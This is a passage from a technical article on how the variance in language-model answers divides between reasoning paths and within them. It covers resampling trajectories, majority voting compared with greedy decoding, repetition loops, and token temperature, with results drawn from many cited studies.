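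Stakes matter only when the answers have payoffs, so suppose that 12 and 18 are the labels of two gambles. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the gap in value by ten, and a softmax with the same beta then picks 12 in 98% of runs. On the path account, larger stakes may make the last step of each route more certain, but this can raise the share of 12 to at most 60%, the combined probability of routes 2 and 3. For the share to exceed 60%, the stakes would have to change the routes. Foster's game experiment allows this kind of comparison, with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000.

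The softmax prediction assumes that beta stays the same. Haile and colleagues warn that the noise may grow with the stakes, and if it grows in proportion, the softmax predicts no change. An experimenter can reduce this problem by raising the payoff of only one option. That option should then become more likely under any fixed distribution of noise, and the size of the increase shows whether one beta fits both sets of choices.

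## How much of the spread comes from the path, and where paths divide

In the three-route example, where the answers 12 and 18 split about 60–40, nearly all the uncertainty is about which route a run takes. The law of total variance puts a number on this. Give each run a score of 1 if it ends in 12 and 0 if it ends in 18, and let q(z) be the probability of 12 once path z is complete. The variance of the score is then

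Var(A) = Var[q(Z)] + E[q(Z) × (1 − q(Z))]

The first term, the between-path spread, measures how much the chance of 12 varies between paths. The second, the within-path spread, is the average variance that remains once the path is fixed.

### Splitting the variance and the entropy

The total variance in the example is 0.596 × 0.404, or 0.241. The less likely answer has a 2% chance on every route, so the variance within each route is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.020. The other 0.221, about 92% of the total, comes from differences between routes. This between-route variance would be zero if every run drew its answer from the same pair of scores, as a one-token reply does.

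Entropy gives a similar split, and it works for any number of answers without turning them into scores. It measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss:

H(A) = I(A;Z) + H(A|Z)

H(A) is the entropy of the answer distribution, and H(A|Z) is the average entropy left once the path is known. The mutual information I(A;Z) = H(A) − H(A|Z) is how much knowing the path reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average.

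| Measure | Total | Between routes | Within a route | Share between routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.241 | 0.221 | 0.020 | 92% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.973 | 0.832 | 0.141 | 85% |

The shares differ because entropy gives more weight to rare outcomes than variance does. When the other answer has a 2% chance, the variance is 8% of a fair coin's, but the entropy is 14% of a fair coin's.

A researcher can estimate the variance split from how often answers disagree. Two answers drawn from the same path disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice that path's variance. In the example, answers from the same path disagree 3.9% of the time, and answers from two separate runs disagree 48.2% of the time. Dividing 3.9 by 48.2 gives the within-path share of the variance, 8%. The same ratio works when there are three or more possible answers.

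These shares depend on where the path ends. Describing the path in more detail can only raise the between-path share, so 92% is a lower limit for the example. Some of the 2% within a route may come from differences between its paths. If every chain of thought ends by stating the answer, as in "so the answer is 18", the between-path share will be close to 100% however the model got there. A high share for complete paths is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning matters. Measuring how early in the path the answer becomes predictable is more informative.

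### What remains once the path is complete

A few studies have looked at the answer probabilities after a finished chain of thought. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had language models judge which of two texts was better, with or without a brief written explanation first. They took the probability of each verdict from the model's scores and calculated its standard deviation, which is 0 for a certain verdict and 0.5 for an even split. The averages were:

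| Model | Benchmark | After an explanation | Without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 0.215 | 0.318 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 0.186 | 0.331 |

GPT-4o's verdicts varied very little once it had written its explanation. Llama's kept more than half of their spread, so the within-path term is not always negligible. If all pairs of texts were alike, a standard deviation of 0.215 would mean a split of about 95–5 between verdicts, and two verdicts after the same explanation would disagree about 9% of the time.

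These figures don't measure the between-path term, because each judge wrote only one explanation per prompt, using greedy decoding. The last column isn't the total spread either, because those judges did not reason first. The explanations were also much shorter than a reasoning model's traces.

The loss of spread lowered accuracy. When the judges instead rated each text from 1 to 9, averaging over Llama's score probabilities gave an accuracy of 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that the model's initial uncertainty disappears as it commits to one reasoning trace. If they are right, the uncertainty has moved into the between-path term, and averaging over several sampled explanations should recover some of it.

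*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) found indirect signs of the same effect in models asked whether a particular object appeared in a photograph. In a version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly, a wrong "yes" had higher answer entropy than a correct one about 90% of the time. In the version that reasons first, this happened 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Singal interprets this as H(A|Z) falling to nearly zero. But the test depends only on how the entropies rank, so the entropies could have stayed large and stopped tracking errors. The result is also based on only 34 wrong "yes" answers from the reasoning version. Another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V, scored 72% on the same test, and Singal attributes the difference to training.

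Other work assumes that most of the spread comes from the path. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the law of total variance to justify one of the scoring rules in *ODAR*, a system that sends questions to different models and chooses among their answers. They apply the law to how surprising each token is, not to the final answer, and they assume "epistemic dominance". The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) describes uncertainty about reasoning as randomness in individual tokens that accumulates from step to step. That mechanism is plausible, but it does not establish how large either variance term is.

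None of these studies measured both terms for the same prompt. With an open model, measuring both would only require reading q at the end of many sampled paths and comparing the variance of q with the average of q(1 − q).

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

Another way to hold the reasoning fixed is to give the same chain of thought to several models. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with seven open reasoning models in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used three data sets of questions on which people disagree, with labels from 100 annotators for each question. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In αNLI, the task is to choose the more likely of two explanations.

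Each model wrote a chain of thought for every question, and each of the seven then answered after reading every model's chains, including its own. This gives a grid of 49 combinations per data set. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy, the average distance between the model's probabilities and the human label shares, and the average correlation between the model's ranking of the options and the human ranking. They then worked out how much of the variance across the grid came from who wrote the chain and how much from who read it:

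| Score | Data set | Writer of the chain | Reader of the chain | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | MNLI | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | SNLI | 98.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Distance from human shares | MNLI | 8.7% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
| Distance from human shares | SNLI | 22.2% | 67.7% | 10.1% |
| Ranking of options | MNLI | 13.1% | 71.1% | 15.7% |
| Ranking of options | SNLI | 3.3% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

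The 99% for accuracy measures something different from the 92% in the three-route example. Each of the 49 numbers is an average over a whole data set. If two models' chains led to different answers on half the questions but to the same overall accuracy, this analysis would show no difference between them. The grid also contains no run-to-run variation. Chen and colleagues note that a model's scores are deterministic once the prompt and chain are fixed, so they needed only one reading per combination.

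The experiment does show that models follow the chain they are given. All seven models scored 64.4% on MNLI with Qwen's chains and 60.9% with Olmo's. Before any reasoning, their accuracies had ranged from 43.7% to 73.4%.

Much of this may be simple copying, since the chains that Chen and colleagues quote end with sentences such as "So, A must be the correct choice." They also cut the chains into ten parts and asked for an answer after each. On MNLI, the writer of the chain explained 4.3% of the variance in accuracy at the halfway point, 65.2% after nine parts and 99.5% at the end. On αNLI, the share rose sooner, reaching 41.7% at the halfway point and 83.5% after nine parts.

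The other two scores are evidence for something like a value. Given the same chain, each model still ranks the options other than the chain's answer in its own way. According to the abstract, model priors account for over 80% of this ranking. That is true for SNLI, but the figure for MNLI is 71%. αNLI has only two options, so the ranking adds no information beyond the choice itself. We would expect a model to keep the same tendency across chains if each option had its own score and the path's effect were added to it.

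The evidence from the distance measure is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues divided each option's raw score by the sum of the scores instead of applying a softmax. For example, scores of 20, 15 and 12 become 43%, 32% and 26%, whereas a softmax at a temperature of 1 gives 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03%. Adding the same constant to every score flattens these shares but leaves a softmax unchanged, so models with generally higher scores would look less certain. As a check, they repeated the MNLI analysis with a softmax at a temperature of 10, and the reader still explained 77%, but that temperature also flattens the probabilities far more than ordinary sampling does.

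The ranking measure does not have this problem, since neither method changes the order of the options. But when one option has a probability of 99%, the order of the others hardly affects the answers a user sees. The value-like component is real in these data, and it would matter most on questions where the chain ends without reaching a verdict.

### Following the answer along the path

To find where paths divide, we can track the chance of each final answer as the model writes. Let p_k be the probability that a run will end in 12, given the first k tokens of its path. Before the first token, p_0 is 0.596, the share of 12 in the answer distribution. Each new token may raise or lower this chance, but the average over all the tokens the model might draw next is always the current value. The changes at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

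Var[q(Z)] = Σ_k E[(p_{k+1} − p_k)²]

where the sum runs over every token in the path. A fork is a point where the next few tokens can change p_k a lot. Text that the model would have written in much the same way on any run adds almost nothing to the sum, even if it contains a calculation the answer depends on.

Suppose that in the three-route example an early sentence decides whether the run takes route 3, and a later one decides between routes 1 and 2. The early sentence moves the chance of answering 12 from 0.596 to either 0.98 or 0.468. If it is 0.468, the later sentence moves it to 0.02 or 0.98. The early sentence then accounts for about 20% of the total variance, the later sentence for 71%, and the final draw for 8%, so the first division between paths need not contribute the most variance.

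No one can calculate p_k exactly for a long chain, but researchers can estimate it by resampling. They stop a path partway, let the model finish it several times, and count how often each answer appears. *Thought Branches* uses this method to test whether the reasons a model gives for a decision caused it.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied resampling to sixteen open models on four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. For each question, they sampled one path of up to 600 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. They then sampled 16 continuations from each of a series of checkpoints, placed at the start of the path and at every sixteenth token after it. A 600-token path takes 624 continuations. They call the resulting series of answer distributions a trajectory.

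A switch occurs whenever the leading answer changes between consecutive checkpoints. A path commits at the first checkpoint where one answer has at least 80% of the continuations and keeps at least that share until the end. In the paper's opening illustration, the answer 12 leads at first, then 18 overtakes it. Entropy alone can miss such a switch, because a 90–10 split has the same entropy whichever answer is ahead.

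The most accurate quarter of the model–benchmark pairs switched 0.68 standard deviations less often than the average for their benchmark and committed 0.53 standard deviations earlier. The quarter with the shortest chains switched more and committed later. Those chains averaged 56 tokens and gave the right answer only 18.6% of the time. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced switching and led to earlier commitment, while a higher sampling temperature delayed commitment.

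Question difficulty may explain the link between switching and errors, without switching causing the errors. On questions it can answer easily, a model will favour the right answer from the first checkpoint and is unlikely to switch.

Some of the switches may also be sampling error. If the true split stays at 60–40, then with 16 continuations at each checkpoint, the less likely answer will lead about 14% of the time and the two will tie another 14%. Since moving into or out of a tie also counts as a switch, about 45% of pairs of consecutive checkpoints would show one even though the true split hadn't changed. The switch counts are most reliable when one answer is far ahead.

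Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also found that trajectories vary a great deal even for the same model on the same benchmark. From their figures, this variation accounts for about 60% of the variance in switching and 64% in when paths commit. But they sampled only one path per question, so these shares combine differences between questions with differences between paths. Most of the sixteen models were also ordinary language models, and 600 tokens is short for a reasoning model.

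In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked only the chance of a correct answer, but they used 128 continuations at each point to estimate it. Their main test was the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They examined correct paths on problems the model did not always solve. The chance of success must rise on average along these paths, because they were selected for ending correctly. Yet depending on the model, it rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of them. It rose suddenly at some point in 36% to 62%, and dropped suddenly in 5% to 41%.

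Some of the rises came from steps that a person would also find hard, such as noticing that the equations in one problem were symmetric in x and y. Other rises came from apparently trivial calculations. The drops often came at the start of an approach that looked promising but failed. In a few paths, the chance stayed near zero until the end, when the model guessed correctly.

A sudden rise shows that other runs often failed to take that step. When Bachmann and colleagues gave a weaker model the first 20% of a stronger model's chain, it could solve some problems it could not solve before. This worked even between unrelated models, such as a small Qwen model and one of OpenAI's open models. The weaker model could finish these solutions but had not found the opening steps on its own.

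### Forks near the start and in the middle

Some paths divide in the first few tokens. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, studied models that could solve school mathematics problems either in prose or by writing a Python program. A model has to pick one before there is any sign of which will work, and the choice shapes the rest of the path.

They fine-tuned models on equal amounts of prose and code solutions, arranged in two ways. When each training problem came with both kinds of solution, the models continued to use both. When each problem came with only one kind, the models' choice between prose and code for any given problem became more predictable, and repeated runs became less likely to include a correct answer.

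A simpler task showed that this confidence was unjustified. The model had to find a path through a network of variables, starting with a choice between two branches with nothing to indicate which was right. After training on correct solutions, the model put a high probability on its chosen branch whether or not it was right. When Nguyen and colleagues had the model work backwards from the target, which removes the choice, it soon solved nearly every problem.

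A narrow answer distribution can mean that the question is easy, or that training has stopped the model from taking other paths. A model that always starts with code on a certain problem may give the same answer on every run, even if it would reach a different one in prose. The between-path variance would not include that difference, because it covers only forks where the model still takes more than one branch.

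Other forks come much later. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, describe earlier work on pivot tokens, which strongly affect the rest of the text. The model's confidence in its next token is typically low at these points. To find one, they generated the first 2,048 tokens of a path by greedy decoding and picked the position where the model's confidence was lowest. They then sampled 32 continuations from that position, took the most common answer, and compared this method with sampling 32 complete paths from the beginning.

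Accuracy was similar whether the reasoning paths branched in the middle or at the start. Qwen3-8B got 81.8% of the 2024 AIME problems right when they branched in the middle and 80.1% when they branched at the start. For a DeepSeek model of the same size, both figures were 86.0%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the DeepSeek model did worse with branching in the middle (62.1% against 66.9%), while Microsoft's Phi-4 did better (70.1% against 67.3%).

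Using 32 continuations from a shared opening worked much better than using one. Greedy decoding alone gave Qwen3-8B only 50.0% on the 2024 problems. This suggests that some important choices come after the opening, because otherwise the continuations would mostly agree and the extra ones would add little. But these results do not show what share of the variance comes after the opening, since two sets of runs can have the same most common answer and quite different spreads.

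Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, cut greedy paths at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and had the model continue from each cut. In the examples they show, the answers soon settled when the model could solve the problem and kept changing when it could not.

Some of these continuations also used greedy decoding, which in principle should have reproduced the rest of the original path. The differences must have come from something other than sampling, perhaps the way the prompt was rebuilt, the length limit, or small numerical variations that can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

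### When the answer settles early

Some long chains contain no late forks. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, tested four reasoning models on school and competition mathematics. They cut each correct path after its first step, its second step and so on, and forced the model to answer immediately. On average, 61% to 93% of the steps came after the point where the model first gave the correct answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median path needed only its first step to reach the correct answer. Harder problems needed more, but even at the highest difficulty level, 46% to 85% of the steps came after that point.

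A forced answer is the one the model would give if it stopped now, while the resampled p_k describes the answers it would reach if it continued. A model may answer 12 when interrupted but reach 18 in most continuations. Zhai and colleagues also looked for the first cut that produced the correct answer, without requiring later cuts to produce it too, so some of these answers may have changed later. When they gave the same partial paths to GPT-4o mini, a model outside the study, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%.

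Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for early commitment inside the model. They used the logit lens, which translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into token probabilities, to estimate the probability the model assigned to the correct answer at each step. They counted the model as committed once that probability passed 30%. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, this measure agreed on only 62% of steps with whether the written text had reached the answer.

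They sorted the disagreements into overlapping types. In 58% of the cases they recorded, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. They report that the committed answer never changed during such steps, which is partly true by definition, since they selected steps where the signal hardly moved. In a better test, they replaced the text of those steps with other text, and accuracy barely changed. Differences in the wording of such steps from run to run would add very little to the spread in answers.

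Before the model samples its first token, its internal state is the same on every run, apart from tiny numerical differences. If that state fixed the answer, all the runs would agree. So when runs disagree, some sampled token must have separated them, even if the model committed to its answer early. That token may have come in the first sentence.

Telling these cases apart requires comparing several paths for the same question, including paths that end in different answers. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives one path per question. Zhai and colleagues sampled three, but they measured redundancy only on correct paths, which all end in the same answer.

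## What majority voting shows about the answer distribution

Sampling several paths for one question is also a popular way to make a model more accurate. Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. The model reasons through the question many times at a temperature above zero, and a program extracts the final answer from each run and selects the most frequent one, ignoring the reasoning. This is usually called majority voting, although the selected answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half.

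The answer that wins a majority vote is an estimate of the most probable answer under m(a|x). Since every run counts once, an answer can win through many individually unlikely paths, as 12 does in the three-route example. Arzhantsev and colleagues treat the vote as the limiting case of marginal sharpening, their method for making an already likely answer more likely.

### Where the vote converges

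Let p₁ be the probability of the most probable answer, p₂ that of the runner-up, and Δ the gap between them. Score a run +1 if it ends in the leading answer, −1 if it ends in the runner-up, and 0 otherwise. The expected score per run is Δ. The runner-up can draw level or win only if the scores of all n runs add up to zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded scores can stray from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than

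exp(−nΔ² / 2)

Every other answer is less probable than the top answer by at least Δ, so the same bound applies to each. With s possible answers, the chance that any other answer gets at least as many votes as the top answer is at most s − 1 times this bound, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The vote therefore converges to the most probable answer, provided no other answer is equally probable.

The proof never uses the correct answer. If the most probable answer is wrong, extra votes only make it more certain to win.

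The gap sets the speed, and because it enters as a square, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The limit above is cautious. For 59.6% against 40.4% and 101 votes it gives 16%, while the less probable answer actually wins about 2.5% of the time. These are the figures for two answers, without the inequality:

| Shares of the two answers | Error with 1 vote | With 11 votes | With 101 votes | Votes for an error of about 2.5% |
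|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 20% | 1% | almost 0% | 9 |
| 59.6–40.4 | 40% | 26% | 2.5% | 101 |
| 55–45 | 45% | 37% | 16% | 380 |
| 51–49 | 49% | 47% | 42% | 9,600 |

### Deciding when to stop

A fixed number of votes is wasteful on questions where the model nearly always gives the same answer, and too small on close ones. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, let the number vary. After each run, their program calculates the probability P that the current leader is the most probable answer, given the votes so far and a small allowance for answers that have not appeared yet. It then computes an approximate Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the votes support the leader:

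s × P / (1 − P)

Here s is the number of different answers seen so far. Sampling stops when the factor reaches a chosen threshold or the number of runs reaches a maximum.

With their settings, three matching answers out of three give a factor of about 89, while a two-to-one split gives about 4. At a threshold of 50, the program would stop in the first case but keep sampling in the second. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/Δ², apart from a logarithmic factor.

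The rule was tested with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. With an average of 3 runs per problem, it matched the accuracy of a fixed 10 runs, and with an average of about 10, it matched the accuracy of a fixed 100.

"Best-of-∞" is their name for a vote with unlimited runs. They estimated its accuracy from at least 80 answers per question. Four of their eleven models show the range on the 2025 AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each:

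| Model | AIME 2025, one answer | AIME 2025, unlimited vote | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, unlimited vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% | 65.8% | 72.7% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 60.0% | 73.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% |

Majority voting improved all eleven models' scores on the AIME, by 4 to 23 percentage points. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Sampling 80 answers to a problem is also not always enough to identify the model's most probable answer. If a model gives one answer with probability 59.6% and another with probability 40.4%, the less probable answer would still get more votes about 4% of the time.

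Voting also works across models, because a mixture of two models' answers is also an answer distribution. On one problem, the most common answer was 188 from GPT-OSS and 240, the correct answer, from Phi-4-reasoning. Drawing 70% of the answers from GPT-OSS and 30% from Phi-4-reasoning raised the limit of voting accuracy from 90.0% to 93.3%, or one more problem solved.

### Why greedy decoding is the better comparison

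A noisy chooser would produce gains like these too, so they are not specific evidence for reasoning paths. The Boltzmann model fitted to the three-route example gives 12 in 59.6% of single choices, and a vote among 101 of its choices gives 12 in 97.5% of cases. The three routes give exactly the same figures, because the result of a vote depends only on m.

Comparing majority voting with greedy decoding distinguishes the two accounts better. If temperature only adds noise to the answer values, the greedy answer is also the most frequent one, as with one-token answers. A single greedy run would then give the answer that the vote approaches after hundreds of runs, so voting could not keep outperforming greedy decoding as the number of runs grows.

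A majority vote over a few samples could still be more accurate than greedy decoding. On the softmax account, if the greedy answer to a question is wrong, the right answer is at most equally probable, so it wins the vote at most half the time, and far less often if it is much less probable. On average, voting can therefore correct at most half of greedy decoding's errors.

In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues tested Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Greedy decoding solved 56.5% of them, and a majority vote among 40 sampled paths solved 74.4%. The gain was 12.5 points on a multiple-choice algebra test but only 1.7 points on a test of common sense.

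Majority voting gained 17.9 points on GSM8K, so it must have correctly answered at least 41% of the questions that greedy decoding missed. This is within the limit of one half, but with 40 votes, the softmax account could explain it only if the right answer was almost as likely as the leading wrong one on most of those questions, which is hard to believe.

A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that voting helps by adding up many paths rather than by finding a more probable path that greedy decoding missed. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its whole path, which lets the few most probable paths dominate the count. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 74.4% to 59.9%, close to the greedy figure. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, the paths had similar weights and accuracy returned to 74.1%. This is not a clean test, because the unadjusted weights also favour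 short paths.

PaLM was not a reasoning model in today's sense, but Al-Khalili and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for a recent one, Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 50.0% with greedy decoding and 80.1% with a vote among 32 complete paths. The vote must therefore have recovered at least 60% of the problems that greedy decoding missed. This is more than is possible under the softmax account, but only by one or two of the 30 problems.

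*Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) reports a smaller difference. With greedy decoding, 56.2% of outputs passed verification, compared with 64.9% for voting at a temperature of 0.8.

### What repetition loops explain

Greedy decoding can also do worse than majority voting because reasoning models sometimes repeat the same text until they reach the length limit, without ever giving an answer.

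Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often this happens on AIME problems. They counted a response as a loop if some sequence of 30 consecutive tokens or words appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, the shares were:

| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Qwen-32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
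| OpenThinker3-1.5B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

A distilled model learns from the reasoning traces of another model, its teacher. Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops to what the distilled model failed to learn. When it has not learned which of several next steps is right, it spreads its probability over all of them, and restating an earlier fact becomes the most probable step. Greedy decoding then picks that step again and again.

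Loops could explain some large accuracy gaps between greedy decoding and sampling. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), the distilled 32B model solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems with greedy decoding and 70% or 80% with sampling, depending on the top-p setting. A loop rate of 37% is high enough to account for the whole difference. Loops may also explain much of Qwen3-8B's 30-point gap, but Pipis and colleagues did not test that model.

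Each answer could still have a fixed value, since greedy decoding may just be a poor way to find the highest one. But this doesn't support the idea that temperature only adds noise to those values, because removing the noise should then produce the best answer, whereas greedy decoding can repeat the same paragraph twenty times.

The loop explanation also covers only some models. In QwQ-32B, loops could explain a deficit of at most about 4 points for greedy decoding. A cleaner test would be to exclude the greedy runs that never finish and compare the remaining greedy answers with the majority vote.

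Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found a pattern that loops are less likely to explain. They sampled four models' answers to mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, typically 1,500 times per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On one common type of question, a model always fails under greedy decoding but does best at a temperature only slightly above zero. These questions are typically easy for the model, whereas Pipis and colleagues found more loops on hard problems than on easy ones in most models. A tiny rise in temperature also does not usually stop a loop.

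If a model gets a question wrong at temperature zero, but the right answer gets the most votes just above zero, then the greedy answer is not the most frequent one. This would contradict any softmax account in which noise only grows with temperature. But the lowest temperature Orly and colleagues list is 0.075, so the failure at exactly zero may be an extrapolation. Also, the success rate in programming covers many different correct programs, none of which needs to be the most frequent output.

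### A noise level that does not depend on temperature

Someone defending Boltzmann noise can instead drop the link between beta and the sampling temperature, and assume the noise arises in the reasoning itself. Greedy decoding follows one reasoning path, so it gets one arbitrary draw of that noise. It would then be right about as often as a single sampled run, and a majority vote over sampled runs would be right more often than either.

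Results from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, fit this picture. They compared greedy decoding with single sampled answers on three sets of questions about images. One of their models gives short answers without reasoning, and another is a reasoning model:

| Question set | Short answers, greedy | Short answers, sampled | Reasoning model, greedy | Reasoning model, sampled |
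|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 45.4% | 43.0% | 54.1% | 53.2% |
| ChartQA | 83.1% | 79.6% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| BLINK | 35.3% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 46.1% |

Without reasoning, greedy decoding was ahead by 2 to 4 points, as expected if it returns the most frequent answer and that answer is often right. With reasoning, the advantage almost disappeared. The models come from different generations (Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL), so reasoning may not be the only cause. These experiments also didn't use majority voting.

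When the reasoning model sampled its reasoning but chose the final answer greedily, its accuracy was 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than with sampling throughout. Noise in the final step therefore lowers accuracy only slightly.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) directly measured the noise in the final step, where the model picks its answer letter. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, answered each GPQA Diamond question 64 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. In the median run that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was at least 700 million times as probable as the next-best one. If noise in the final draw had caused the disagreement, the two probabilities would usually have been close, so the disagreement began before the final letter. The measurement does not show where in the reasoning it began, because many of the chains had probably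 already stated their answer.

The softmax account can therefore still hold despite the greedy comparison, but beta then no longer predicts the effect of changing the temperature, and the noise is the variation between reasoning paths. It is still disputed whether that variation behaves like a softmax with one noise level. Settling this requires changing the options or the stakes, because voting results are not enough.

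### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting accuracy levels off at the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct. After that, more runs only affect the vote on questions whose top answers are almost equally probable. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) reports that voting levels off quickly on the AIME and GPQA for both Qwen3 models and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

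*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also found early plateaus, and in some configurations accuracy fell with many samples. It attributes the decline to noise on problems that the model had already solved. A simpler explanation is that voting converges on the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. If each run has a 45% chance of giving the right answer and a 55% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a majority vote among 101 runs is right only 16% of the time.

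Bahuguna found that voting among 64 runs instead of taking one lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of questions improved a lot. The largest gain on a single question was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

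These questions are hard for small models. When a model is right about a third of the time, its most frequent answer is probably wrong on most questions, so voting hurts on most of them, as expected. The results would be very different on a benchmark that the model mostly gets right.

How large a share the right answer needs depends on where the other votes go. Komiyama and colleagues list the counts for each problem of the 2025 AIME, which include these:

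| Model | Problem | Correct runs | Correct answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 204 | 204 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30 | 48 of 160 (30%) | 240 | 240 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 22 | 45 of 160 (28%) | 237 | 60671 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 15 | 0 of 160 | 735 | 147 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 0 of 85 | 735 | 147 |

On problem 13, GPT-OSS gave the right answer only a fifth of the time, but that answer still won the majority vote because the wrong answers were scattered. On problem 22, Phi-4-reasoning was right more often than that, but a wrong answer got more votes, even though it was not a whole number below 1,000, as all AIME answers are. On problem 15, two models from different companies never found the right answer and both most often gave 147, so they may well have taken the same wrong approach.

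### Whether wrong answers scatter or cluster

Wang and colleagues suggested that voting works because correct lines of reasoning agree on their answer more often than faulty ones do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning affects wrong answers by comparing Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. Two sizes of the model answered every question in five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

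Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. On the 500 mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the 8B model, and the number of different answers the model produced fell from 522 to 339. Models make fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the two modes fail on different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The result held in all nine comparisons with enough data.

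Clustering among the wrong answers does not by itself favour either account of the noise. It could arise because several paths share a mistaken approach, but a softmax with a higher beta would also concentrate the wrong answers on the most attractive one.

Clustered errors should make voting less useful, and they may do so where voting matters, on questions that fewer than half the runs answered correctly. On those questions, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time in reasoning models and 14.4% in the others, though this difference could be due to chance. But switching reasoning on also reduced the share of such questions from 37% to 14%. On the mathematics problems, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

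Agreement between runs is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. In Bahuguna's data, even on the questions where runs agreed most, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B.

Giving more weight to confident runs does not seem to help either. Althoubi tried seven such schemes on eight model configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly improved on the plain vote. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, a higher probability for the final answer was associated with more errors after controlling for other signals. Once a reasoning path has led to a wrong answer, the model can assign that answer a probability close to 1.

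## Temperature applied to tokens, to whole outputs and to answers

A majority vote returns a model's most common answer more often than a single run does. A low sampling temperature doesn't necessarily have the same effect, because it favours likely tokens rather than likely answers.

There are three operations here that are easy to confuse. Each raises some probability to a power α and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

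| Operation | What it raises to the power α | When it rescales |
|---|---|---|
| Token tempering | The probability of each token, given the text before it | At every token |
| Power distribution | The probability of a complete output, reasoning and answer together | Once, over all outputs |
| Marginal sharpening | m(a\|x), the probability of an answer summed over all paths | Once, over all answers |

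The temperature setting applies token tempering with α = 1/T, because dividing each token's score by T before the softmax raises its probability to the power 1/T.

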